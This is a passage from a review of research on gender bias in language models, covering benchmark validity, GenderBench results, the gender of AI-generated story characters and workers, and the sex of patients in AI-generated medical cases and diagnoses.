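Lum and colleagues tested whether the short "accountant is" test predicts bias in longer texts. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male and half with mostly female workforces, and generated at least 30 texts for each occupation and task. They ran both kinds of test on three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, an older Google model. They then ranked the seven models from least to most biased on each test and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

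| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. The 13B version of Llama 2 scored as the least biased of the three sizes on all three measures of the short test. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in three of nine comparisons, as expected by chance. Results on one longer task also did not reliably predict results on another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across all nine models in the study, including GPT-4 and Mixtral. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may therefore still write skewed personas.

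With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate link, and there may well be one for skew in stories and personas. But nobody has shown that the short test is a reliable guide, so anyone interested in bedtime stories should still test those directly.

Direct questioning has a similar problem, because a model's answers can differ from what it writes in other formats. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns* tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, on the same 22 roles in two formats. For the five general-purpose models, direct answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. When the models wrote scripts and other media instead, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight, and the mean score moved 0.72 towards men on a scale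 from −2 to +2. Part of that shift comes from the scoring, since a direct answer can be "mostly men" while a character is simply a man. About three quarters of the shift remained when the direct answers were reduced to the same three values as the stories.

The score shows a male skew here that a correlation with the survey could miss, because the correlation would not change if a model made every role more male by the same amount.

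### Models that pass the obvious tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with GPT-4, which seemed unbiased. The model chose "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions and overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Some of the words have to do with home and family, and the others with work. If $N(\text{Julia}, \text{home})$ is the number of home words that the model labels "Julia", the score is

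$$\frac{N(\text{Julia}, \text{home})}{N(\text{Julia})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben}, \text{work})}{N(\text{Ben})} - 1$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means a perfect reversal. In a version of the test with seven science words and seven humanities words, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of the science words and "girl" after five of the humanities words, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Random labelling would produce a split at least this stereotypical about one time in seven, so a single reply is weak evidence. But when Bai and colleagues averaged over many prompts, all eight models linked boys with science. The tests were run in spring 2024 on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

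To test whether the associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and asked which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. Most of the bias disappeared when a prompt mentioned only one person and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Asking the model to choose between two people reveals preferences that don't show up when it is asked about one, but it can also exaggerate them, because the model has to give each person a different workshop even if its preference is slight.

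The association scores predicted the decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at the maximum association as at no association. However, GPT-4 wrote the word list and then made the decision in the same prompt, so the list may have influenced the decision. Bai and colleagues also note that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which may make the decisions less like real use.

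This finding and those of Lum and colleagues can both be true, because the two teams asked different questions. Lum and colleagues asked whether a short test can rank models by their bias on a different task. Bai and colleagues asked whether, within one model, a stronger association goes with a more biased choice about the same subject. A short test could help predict those choices within one model even if it were no use for ranking models on a different task.

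Researchers have since applied the comparison format to medicine. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, about 66% of valid decisions went against the marginalised group, compared with the 50% expected without bias. That figure pools 24 sets of tests, including some on race, so it doesn't isolate gender bias.

### GenderBench

GenderBench puts many of these formats into one free software package. Its 14 probes, each a set of prompts with its own scoring rule, measure 19 kinds of behaviour using 60,469 prompts in total. The latest published results, in GenderBench (2025), date from May 2025 and cover 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Every score runs from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased).

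| What the probe tests | Format | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Direct questioning | 0.02–0.08 |
| Guesses about a boy or a girl (BBQ) | Forced choice with abstention | 0.00–0.24 |
| Whether men or women would say a sentence | Forced choice with abstention | 0.11–0.69 |
| Accuracy on medical questions | Gender swap | 0.00–0.02 |
| Who is right in a couple's quarrel | Gender swap | 0.13–0.63 |
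| Balance of men and women in characters with a given job | Open generation | 0.08–0.23 |
| Match between characters' gender and job stereotypes | Open generation | 0.57–0.84 |

Models from different companies behaved similarly. They did well on questions that were blunt or had a checkable answer, and did worst when writing characters. Most of the characters were women, and the models also tended to side with the woman in quarrels. Yet the characters' jobs closely followed stereotypes, so a high share of women can coexist with strong stereotyping.

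The project also grades models from A ("healthy") to D ("catastrophic"). In the GenderBench results of March 2025, every model got an A for decision-making except GPT-4o, which got a B. For creative writing, ten models got a C, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B got a D. Pikuliak calls the grade thresholds subjective and says they follow an egalitarian view. In the May version, a model gets the best grade that falls within its margin of error. This rule favors the models, especially when a probe collects few texts, because a smaller sample has a wider margin.

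Averages across the probes are even harder to interpret, because near-zero scores on hiring and medical questions pull down the high scores on characters. The averages range only from 0.13 to 0.17, which makes the models look nearly identical and nearly unbiased.

Pikuliak lists several limits of GenderBench. Most of its probes use a single prompt template, although a small change of wording can alter a model's answer. The stereotypes are those of contemporary Western societies, all the prompts are in English, and coverage of non-binary people is incomplete. The last problem is common across the field. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as binary. GenderBench also leaves out long conversations, and Pikuliak stresses that a good score can't rule out bias in situations that no probe covers.

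The medical probe changes the patient's gender and checks whether the model still picks the right answer to an exam question. None of the 14 probes tests whether what a model says about the symptoms of "patients" or the career paths of "workers" is true of women, although this is central to male defaults.

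## Which gender models give to characters and workers

When an English prompt leaves gender open, the gender models give characters depends heavily on the kind of text requested. In recent tests, models left most talking animals without a gender and made nearly all the others male. But they made most of the workers in their stories women, and GPT-4o showed both patterns.

### Talking animals

In August, *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reported that AI models had practically erased female characters from children's stories. The claim comes from a University of Washington experiment in which Finkley, Li and Walsh (*Neutrality Bites*, 2026) gave six models lines such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" and asked for up to three sentences to complete them. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place and the temperature, and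 collected 23,800 stories. They then used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

The animal was male in 9,673 stories (40.6%) and female in 513 (2.2%). In nearly all the others, the model wrote "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". Only eight of 3,400 bears were female, and more than half of all the female animals were cats. Even 513 may be too high, because the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the software had mislabelled about a fifth of the stories it marked as feminine.

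People also leaned male when Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, gave 1,327 of them almost the same unfinished line. Walsh had earlier studied 300 popular children's books, in which a frog or a wolf was "he" more than 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington (2026).

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
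|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The people all wrote about a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. The male share was 21% lower than in the people's stories, and the female share was 79% lower.

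Finkley and colleagues conclude that "neutrality bites." They suggest that developers may have trained models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and that female characters disappeared as a result. The river stories fit this explanation, but the differences between models don't fit it well. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet it had the most balanced mix when it did choose one, while GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and was among the most lopsided. Six models are too few to settle whether the explanation is right, and the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained most of them. In Nield's report, Walsh calls the explanation a hypothesis.

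### Stories for children

The prompt in that experiment never mentions children, although talking animals are common in children's books. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked for simple stories a child could understand. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1. Of their 148,082 stories, 28,668 came from a prompt with no further conditions.

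The researchers used a list of 14,255 terms to count male and female names and words in each story, then subtracted the female share from the male share. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.432, meaning about 72% of the gendered terms were male. Three of the other models had gaps between 0.386 and 0.468. The smallest model's gap was −0.057, close to balance, but human readers rated its stories the worst. When the prompt asked for a particular trait or kind of ending, such as a caring character or a bad ending, GPT-4o's gap fell to 0.283.

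*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for either a daughter or a son. Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words related to agency, such as assertiveness and achievement, and 6.7% fewer related to warmth and relationships than stories for daughters. All 15 models with enough usable stories showed the same pattern, although for one of them the difference was too small to be sure of. The differences in vocabulary are modest, and because the prompt states the child's gender, they are evidence of stereotyping rather than of a male default.

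### More women, in the usual order

The direction reverses for workers. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, to write the opening of a story about someone in a given occupation and include the main character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and software inferred the character's gender from the name.

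Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up at least 80% in five. In the median occupation, men were fewer than 20% of every model's characters, compared with 47% in the American workforce. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women.

The order of the occupations, from most female to most male, changed much less. Chen and colleagues compared each model's order with two others, one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used a measure called Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of jobs. If two rankings agree about which job in a pair is more male, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree it is discordant. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

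$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics. Gemma 2 2B had a tau of 0.741 with the ratings and 0.664 with the statistics, so it ordered about 87% of pairs the same way as the ratings and about 83% the same way as the statistics. For GPT-4o, these percentages were 78% and 77%.

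These differences are small, and part of them may come from the data. The labour statistics combine some related jobs, such as writers and authors, which makes that ranking coarser, and the ratings are from 2003. The study is good evidence that the order remains stereotyped, but weaker evidence that models follow opinion rather than the real workforce.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training raised the share of women among GPT-4o's main characters. They compared it with GPT-2 XL, a much older model without this kind of training, whose main characters were 82% men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data. The comparisons between versions of OLMo described earlier are a better test, and there too the share of women rose after post-training.

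### One gender per job

If 80% of the lawyers a model generates are women, the model could be mixing men and women under each prompt, or generating nearly all women under some prompts and nearly all men under others. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examined how much models' outputs vary when the prompt stays the same. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each profile included fields such as gender, name, age and salary.

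In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every single profile the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender, and Gemini gave 89%. The researchers also measured variety using entropy. If a share $p$ of the workers are women, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even gender split has an entropy of 1, a 90/10 split 0.47, and a job with only one gender 0. The real occupations averaged 0.66, while the models ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini.

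The models usually gave each job the same majority gender as it has in the real workforce. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, they reversed it, and 20 of those reversals turned a majority of men into a majority of women. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of American chefs. Gemini made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. But the models exaggerated the share of men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

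On average across the occupations, the models slightly over-represented women. But a regression pooling all four models put women 6.1 percentage points below their real share in a typical job, where about 36% of workers are women. Separate regressions put women 7 to 11 points above their real share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 7.6 points below it for Gemini, so the pooled figure is a poor summary of the four models. The regression method gives less weight to unusual jobs, which may be why Gemini's estimate falls below the real share even though it portrayed many engineers as women.

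### What a balanced total can hide

A model can produce equal numbers of men and women and still misrepresent the share of women in every job. Suppose there are ten equally common jobs, in which women hold 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of the posts, or half overall. If a model gives every character the majority gender for their job, five jobs will have only women and five will have only men. Half of the characters will still be women, but the share of women in each job will be wrong by an average of 25 percentage points.

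A model can also raise the share of women in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. Suppose post-training triples the odds that a character is a woman. A job with 20% women then rises to 43%, one with 50% to 75%, and one with 80% to 92%. The ranking stays the same, so the two main findings of Chen and colleagues do not contradict each other.

Pooling results across models can hide differences as much as pooling jobs can. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Face analysis software classified 93.7% of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as men. The combined figure of 61.5% women suggests only a mild lean, although the two models leaned strongly in opposite directions.

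### Gender added in rewriting

A message about a colleague, unlike a story, refers to a real person, so a model that adds "he" when rewriting the message may get that person's gender wrong.

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test for this. Its 640 short English texts, all written by people, refer to someone by name, job, title or family role. Some use "he" or "she" for that person, and others use "they" or no pronoun. The benchmark can test summaries as well as rewrites, but the first published results cover only rewrites. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text as journalism and then as humor.

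When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one, such as "she" for a nurse or "he" for a doctor. Even when the word had no strong association with either gender, as with "healthcare worker", the models tended to default to male, adding "he" more often than "she".

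The models sometimes also assigned a gender to other people in the text. GPT-4o changed "salesperson" to "salesman" and portrayed the author of a message about hunting as a man.

In a few cases the models did the opposite and removed a gender. In one text, for example, Gemini changed a male florist to "they". Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype or the job had no strong stereotype. These few examples suggest another way in which neutral wording can be lopsided, by removing the gender of people who don't fit the stereotype and keeping it for those who do.

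### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions in different studies.

| What GPT-4o wrote | How researchers read gender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three sentences about a talking animal | Pronouns for the animal | 40.2% male, 2.8% female |
| A simple story for a child | All gendered names and words | About 72% of these words male |
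| The opening of a story about a worker | The main character's name | Men 19 points below their workforce share, on average across jobs |

One likely reason is that the last prompt mentions a job. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not on stories about bears. Kotek and colleagues suspect something similar, because the models they tested made fewer mistakes with jobs, which most gender benchmarks test, than with titles and family roles. Neither team had direct evidence of what the developers did. Mentioning a job also does not always produce more women. The study that compared direct questions with scripts and other media across four countries included jobs and still found a male skew.

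When a prompt mentions neither a job nor an animal, models may make the character male or female about equally often. In the 40 ChatGPT stories about "a person" in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, the main character was "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and had no pronoun in three. Women are 59% of the characters with a gender, but with so few stories the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true split could easily be even.

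The prompts also differ in whether they let a model leave gender open. A model can call an animal "it" for three sentences, but a worker's full name usually indicates a gender, and the profiles of American workers had a gender field that the model had to fill in. Tests that use only named characters don't show how often the model would have left gender open.

The results also depend on how researchers identify gender. Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words throughout each story, including those for minor characters, while Chen and colleagues looked only at the main character's name. The software Chen and colleagues used excluded a name as neutral only if its estimated gender balance was between 49% and 51%, so it assigned a gender to many names that both men and women use. But its labels matched human labels in 98.8% of 3,000 sampled stories, so misread names can't account for such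 a large surplus of women.

Even a small change in a prompt's wording can affect which pronouns a model uses. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models on sentences about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction, as a typical test does. In most of the models, these changes shifted an average of around half of the combined share of "he", "she" and "they" from one pronoun to another. A shift of that size would occur if "he" fell from 70% to 20% and "they" rose from 10% to 60%.

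Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias produced more "they" and less "he". When Gao and Kreiss made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted or reversed. But some of their changes were not minor. One prompt asks for the first "word" that comes to mind and another asks for the first "gendered pronoun", so different answers are to be expected.

The image study shows the effect of wording more clearly, because its four prompts mean nearly the same thing. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being", 92% for "an individual" and 63.7% for "a person", but only 27.5% for "someone". If Balestrio had tested only "someone", the model would have seemed to default to women.

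## Patients' sex in generated cases and diagnoses

Most of the patients that language models invent are men, even though most of the workers they invent are women. Medical teachers already use models to write practice cases, so a student could work through dozens of heart cases with hardly any women among them. In diagnosis, a real patient's sex is usually in the notes, so the concern is instead whether models give equally good answers for a man and a woman with the same findings.

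### Heart patients who are mostly men

In 2024, Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write short patient cases, or vignettes, for 18 conditions and compared the patients with US statistics, a method later studies followed. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* that for 12 of the 18 conditions, GPT-4's proportions of men and women differed from the real ones by more than 20 percentage points.

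Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, adapted ten of Zack's prompts to heart and blood vessel disease. A typical prompt asks for a brief presentation of a patient with a named condition, including "complete demographic information". They ran each prompt 100 times for each of 15 conditions on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which produced 15,000 cases per model.

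GPT-4 generated too many men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men were 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half of real ones. GPT-4o did better, generating too many men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women for the other four, by an average of 17. But 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real ones.

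Krieger and colleagues chose conditions that differ, or are thought to differ, between the sexes to give themselves the best chance of finding a bias. The count of 14 out of 15 is therefore a poor guide to medicine as a whole.

### Exaggeration or male default?

If 61% of real heart attack patients are men but 93% of those in a model's generated cases are, the model may be exaggerating whichever sex is in the majority, or it may lean towards men whatever the disease. Testing the model on diseases that affect mostly women, or both sexes equally, can distinguish these explanations.

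Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, included both kinds. They had seven open models each write 1,000 synthetic health records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all. The table gives the share of women in the records for some of these diseases, as written by the largest model from each of the three model families. The shares are slightly low because some records gave no sex.

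| Disease | Real US patients | Qwen 14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Major depression | 63% | 99% | 85% | 44% |
| Huntington's disease | 50% | 24% | 8% | 20% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Hypertension | 48% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| COVID-19 | 45% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

Exaggeration of real sex differences explains much of this. The models made nearly all arthritis patients women, which a simple lean towards men would not produce. But exaggeration can't explain the results for Huntington's disease, which affects men and women about equally. All seven models made between 62% and 91% of these patients men.

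The results for depression also hint at a male default. About 63% of real patients are women, yet Yi 34B generated more men than women with the disease. About 60% of real patients with hepatitis B and tuberculosis are men, but for both diseases all three models in the table made at least 89% of patients men. The models seem to exaggerate a modest male majority more reliably than a modest female one, though depression is only one disease. They probably switch from generating mostly men to generating mostly women when the real share of women is between 50% and 63%, but none of the 17 diseases with published shares falls in that range.

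Larger models within a family tended to be more lopsided, but Huang and colleagues did not find the trend statistically significant. All seven models are old.

Docking and colleagues repeated Zack's test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Across the 18 conditions, the share of women was too low by a median of 27 percentage points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. O3-mini was off by more than 20 points in 10 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 12, so they were little or no better than GPT-4. Both models consistently exaggerated the majority sex's share of patients.

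The researchers also read the intermediate steps behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's cases. These steps described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a matching patient, without using any figures. That is a sensible way to write one typical case, but a model that writes each case separately can't adjust for the sex of earlier patients. If it picks the likelier sex every time, a 61% majority becomes 100%.

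The clearest evidence of a male default comes from a prompt that named no disease. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, had two OpenAI models play 250 British patients each and inferred the patients' gender from their first names. Men made up 65% of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 93% of those from a model the paper calls GPT-4-mini, compared with 49% of the population.

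The 232 male patients (93%) were mostly variations on one character. GPT-4-mini named 186 of its 250 patients John and used only nine different full names in all. Every patient was between 25 and 56 years old.

Othman, Flaharty and colleagues (2025) generated 1,692 vignettes of children and adults with 282 genetic conditions for *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, and reported the patients' sex as a side observation. Llama 2 70B wrote about 7.3 boys for every girl. GPT-3.5 wrote 4.4 boys for every girl and 2.7 men for every woman. Excluding conditions that mainly affect one sex did not significantly change these ratios, so real prevalence doesn't explain them.

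When Othman and colleagues added reference text about each condition to the prompt, the adult patients Llama 2 generated went from 1.5 men for every woman to 1.8 women for every man. The male default may therefore be strongest when a model has little specific information to work from, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test this.

### Guessing the sex of a patient

A model that invents male patients does not necessarily label a patient male when someone else wrote the case. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes across 44 medical specialties, designed so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial steps towards a diagnosis. They removed every indication of the patient's sex and told four models to answer "male" or "female". They ran each vignette ten times on each model at each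 of three temperatures.

At the middle temperature, GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek's chat model 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 36%. Veenhuizen and O'Malley's "GPT-4-mini" is probably the same model as GPT-4o mini, because their version dates match. If so, 93% of the patients in the cases it generated were men, but it guessed "female" for most patients in cases other people wrote.

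The sex assigned to patients depended more on the specialty than on the model. All four models labelled every cardiology and urology patient male and every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by describing cardiology patients as often labelled female. However, there were only 50 vignettes for 44 specialties, so most specialties can have had only one or two. The 100% female result for psychiatry therefore comes from the models giving the same answer each time to a very small number of vignettes, and it may not hold for other psychiatric patients.

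Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that disease prevalence can't explain such uniform answers, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. But a model that always gives its best guess will say "female" every time even if only 60% of such patients are women, so forced guesses can't show whether the model is relying on a stereotype or on prevalence.

When the models were allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini did so every time, Claude in 84% of cases, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. When Claude did guess, it said "female" three times as often as "male", while the guesses of Gemini and DeepSeek were almost evenly split. Much of the skew in the first experiment therefore came from forcing an answer, though a teacher who asks for a case with complete demographic information also forces one.

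### The same notes with the sex changed

Krieger and colleagues also tested diagnosis, using 50 consecutive notes on heart and circulation patients from a database covering one large hospital. They made a male and a female version of each note. They ran each version through GPT-4o 100 times, each time asking for the ten most likely diagnoses in order, and then checked how high the patient's actual discharge diagnosis ranked.

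Changing the patient's sex made no statistically significant difference in 39 of the 50 notes. GPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis lower when the patient was a woman in eight notes and higher in three. The table gives the average position of the right diagnosis for these 11 notes, with 1 at the top of the list.

| Actual diagnosis | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 |
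| Atrial flutter | 10.61 | 8.88 |
| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 |
| Heart attack (ST-elevation) | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 10.87 | 10.35 |
| Heart attack (non-ST-elevation) | 10.91 | 10.47 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Pulmonary embolism (one patient) | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| Pulmonary embolism (another patient) | 10.04 | 10.52 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | 1.43 |

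Most of the shifts are small. The lists had only ten places, so averages above 10 imply that the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as something like 11th. For the non-ST-elevation heart attack, GPT-4o usually left out the right answer for both sexes. For atrial fibrillation, it nearly always put the right answer first for both. The aneurysm is the most worrying case, because a drop from about sixth to ninth could plausibly change what a doctor checks early. Krieger and colleagues did not measure delays in care, and they describe the results as hypothesis-generating.

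The result for coronary artery disease also contains an error. The paper gives the difference in average rank between the sexes as 0.04 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.89, which does not contain 0.04. A missing minus sign would explain this, but an interval from −0.86 to 0.89 would include zero, so there would be no clear difference. The abstract nevertheless lists coronary artery disease first among the conditions that GPT-4o diagnosed less accurately in women.

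Even the overall tilt against women is uncertain. If each of the 11 shifts were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time.

Doctors have a long record of mistaking women's heart symptoms for anxiety, so the researchers also compared how GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder for men and women in the 11 notes. It ranked higher for women in four. The paper describes this as misdiagnosing women with anxiety "instead of" the heart condition, which overstates at least one case. In the atrial fibrillation note, anxiety ranked about eighth for the man and between sixth and seventh for the woman, while atrial fibrillation stayed close to first for both. The description fits the atrial flutter note better, but GPT-4o ranked anxiety above the right diagnosis for the man as well as the woman.

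### How much of a difference is noise?

Tsintsiper and colleagues restored the patient's sex to their vignettes and had the four models list the five most likely diagnoses for the male and female versions. They combined the answers from ten repeats into one list for each version. At the middle temperature, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of the pairs for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

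A pair counts toward these percentages if a single diagnosis is replaced, so the percentages can be large even when the lists are similar. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses have a Jaccard overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The models' average overlaps ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, so the lists in a pair typically differed by about one diagnosis in five, or less.

The study also lacks the same-sex repeats that a swap test needs. Randomness clearly contributed, since the share of GPT-4o mini's pairs with different diagnoses rose from 62% to 90% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, with the same vignettes. Without those repeats, the figures of 58% to 78% are best read as upper limits on the effect of the patient's sex. They also don't show which sex got the better list of diagnoses.

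Krieger and colleagues handled this better by comparing 100 lists for the woman with 100 for the man, which let them see how much the lists varied within each sex. But repeating the same text doesn't show how a model reacts to a trivial change in wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this on 919 vignettes from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers about as often as paraphrasing the case without changing its meaning, around 15% of the time. A difference found by swapping gender in one note may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to gender. A shift in the same direction across many notes would be better evidence of a gender effect.

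In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in about 23,000 cases and compared GPT-4.1's explanations. The explanations were similar overall, but they differed in the risk factors and guidelines they cited and in how they ordered the possible diagnoses, even when the final diagnosis was the same.

### When a sex difference is medically right

Identical answers for men and women are not always the goal. Ovarian torsion belongs on the list for a young woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen, and not on a man's. Where both sexes can have a disease, the test is whether sex changes its probability. If $D$ is the disease and $S$ the symptoms, then

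$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The first factor on the right is how common the disease is among similar patients. The second is how strongly the symptoms point to it. Either can differ between men and women.

Suppose 6% of men and 3% of women who come to a clinic with some complaint have heart disease, and a certain set of symptoms is five times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. A man with these symptoms then has about a 24% chance of heart disease, and a woman about 13%. A model would be right to rank heart disease somewhat lower for the woman, but probably wrong to recommend tests only for the man, because a 13% chance is still far too high to ignore.

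Differences in prevalence complicate Krieger's largest result. Abdominal aortic aneurysm is several times as common in men as in women, so some drop in rank is expected for a woman, even though the diagnosis was correct for this patient. Anxiety disorders are more common in women, which could move anxiety up a woman's list. But the most likely diagnosis is not always the one to rule out first, because missing a heart attack does more harm than missing a panic attack.

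Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, point out that women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have no chest pressure. This describes $P(S \mid D)$, the probability of a symptom given the disease. A common mistake is to infer from it that chest pressure is a weaker warning sign in a woman who has it. The evidence on whether it is weaker is mixed.

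In a March 2026 test, three online symptom checkers were each given four sets of symptoms, once for "John" and once for "Jane". Differences appeared in both directions. When the symptoms included chest pressure, Isabel Healthcare ranked a heart attack first for John and third for Jane. When they didn't, it ranked a heart attack third for John and first for Jane. Each set was entered only once per profile, always for John first, so chance or the order of entry could explain any single difference.

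Docus AI, which uses a language model, received a description of fatigue, nausea, shortness of breath and pain in the jaw and upper back. It rated the probability of an acute heart problem as high for John and moderate for Jane, and its advice was more urgent for John. John's output included the claim that such atypical symptoms occur "especially in males", while Jane's included the claim that they occur "especially in women". These answers are hard to defend whatever the true statistics are, because the two claims contradict each other and the one about women is a reason to rate Jane's risk higher.

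Models are also unreliable at judging when a patient's sex matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B whether the patient's gender was relevant or necessary to a diagnosis, while telling the models to answer as a man, as a woman or with no stated gender. In neurology, Llama called the patient's gender relevant in none of the cases when answering as a woman, a third when answering as a man, and half when given no gender. GPT-4.1's rate was the same in all three conditions. But in infectious diseases, with no stated gender, both models called the patient's gender necessary more often than relevant, which is inconsistent because anything necessary to a diagnosis is also relevant to it.

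### Newer models

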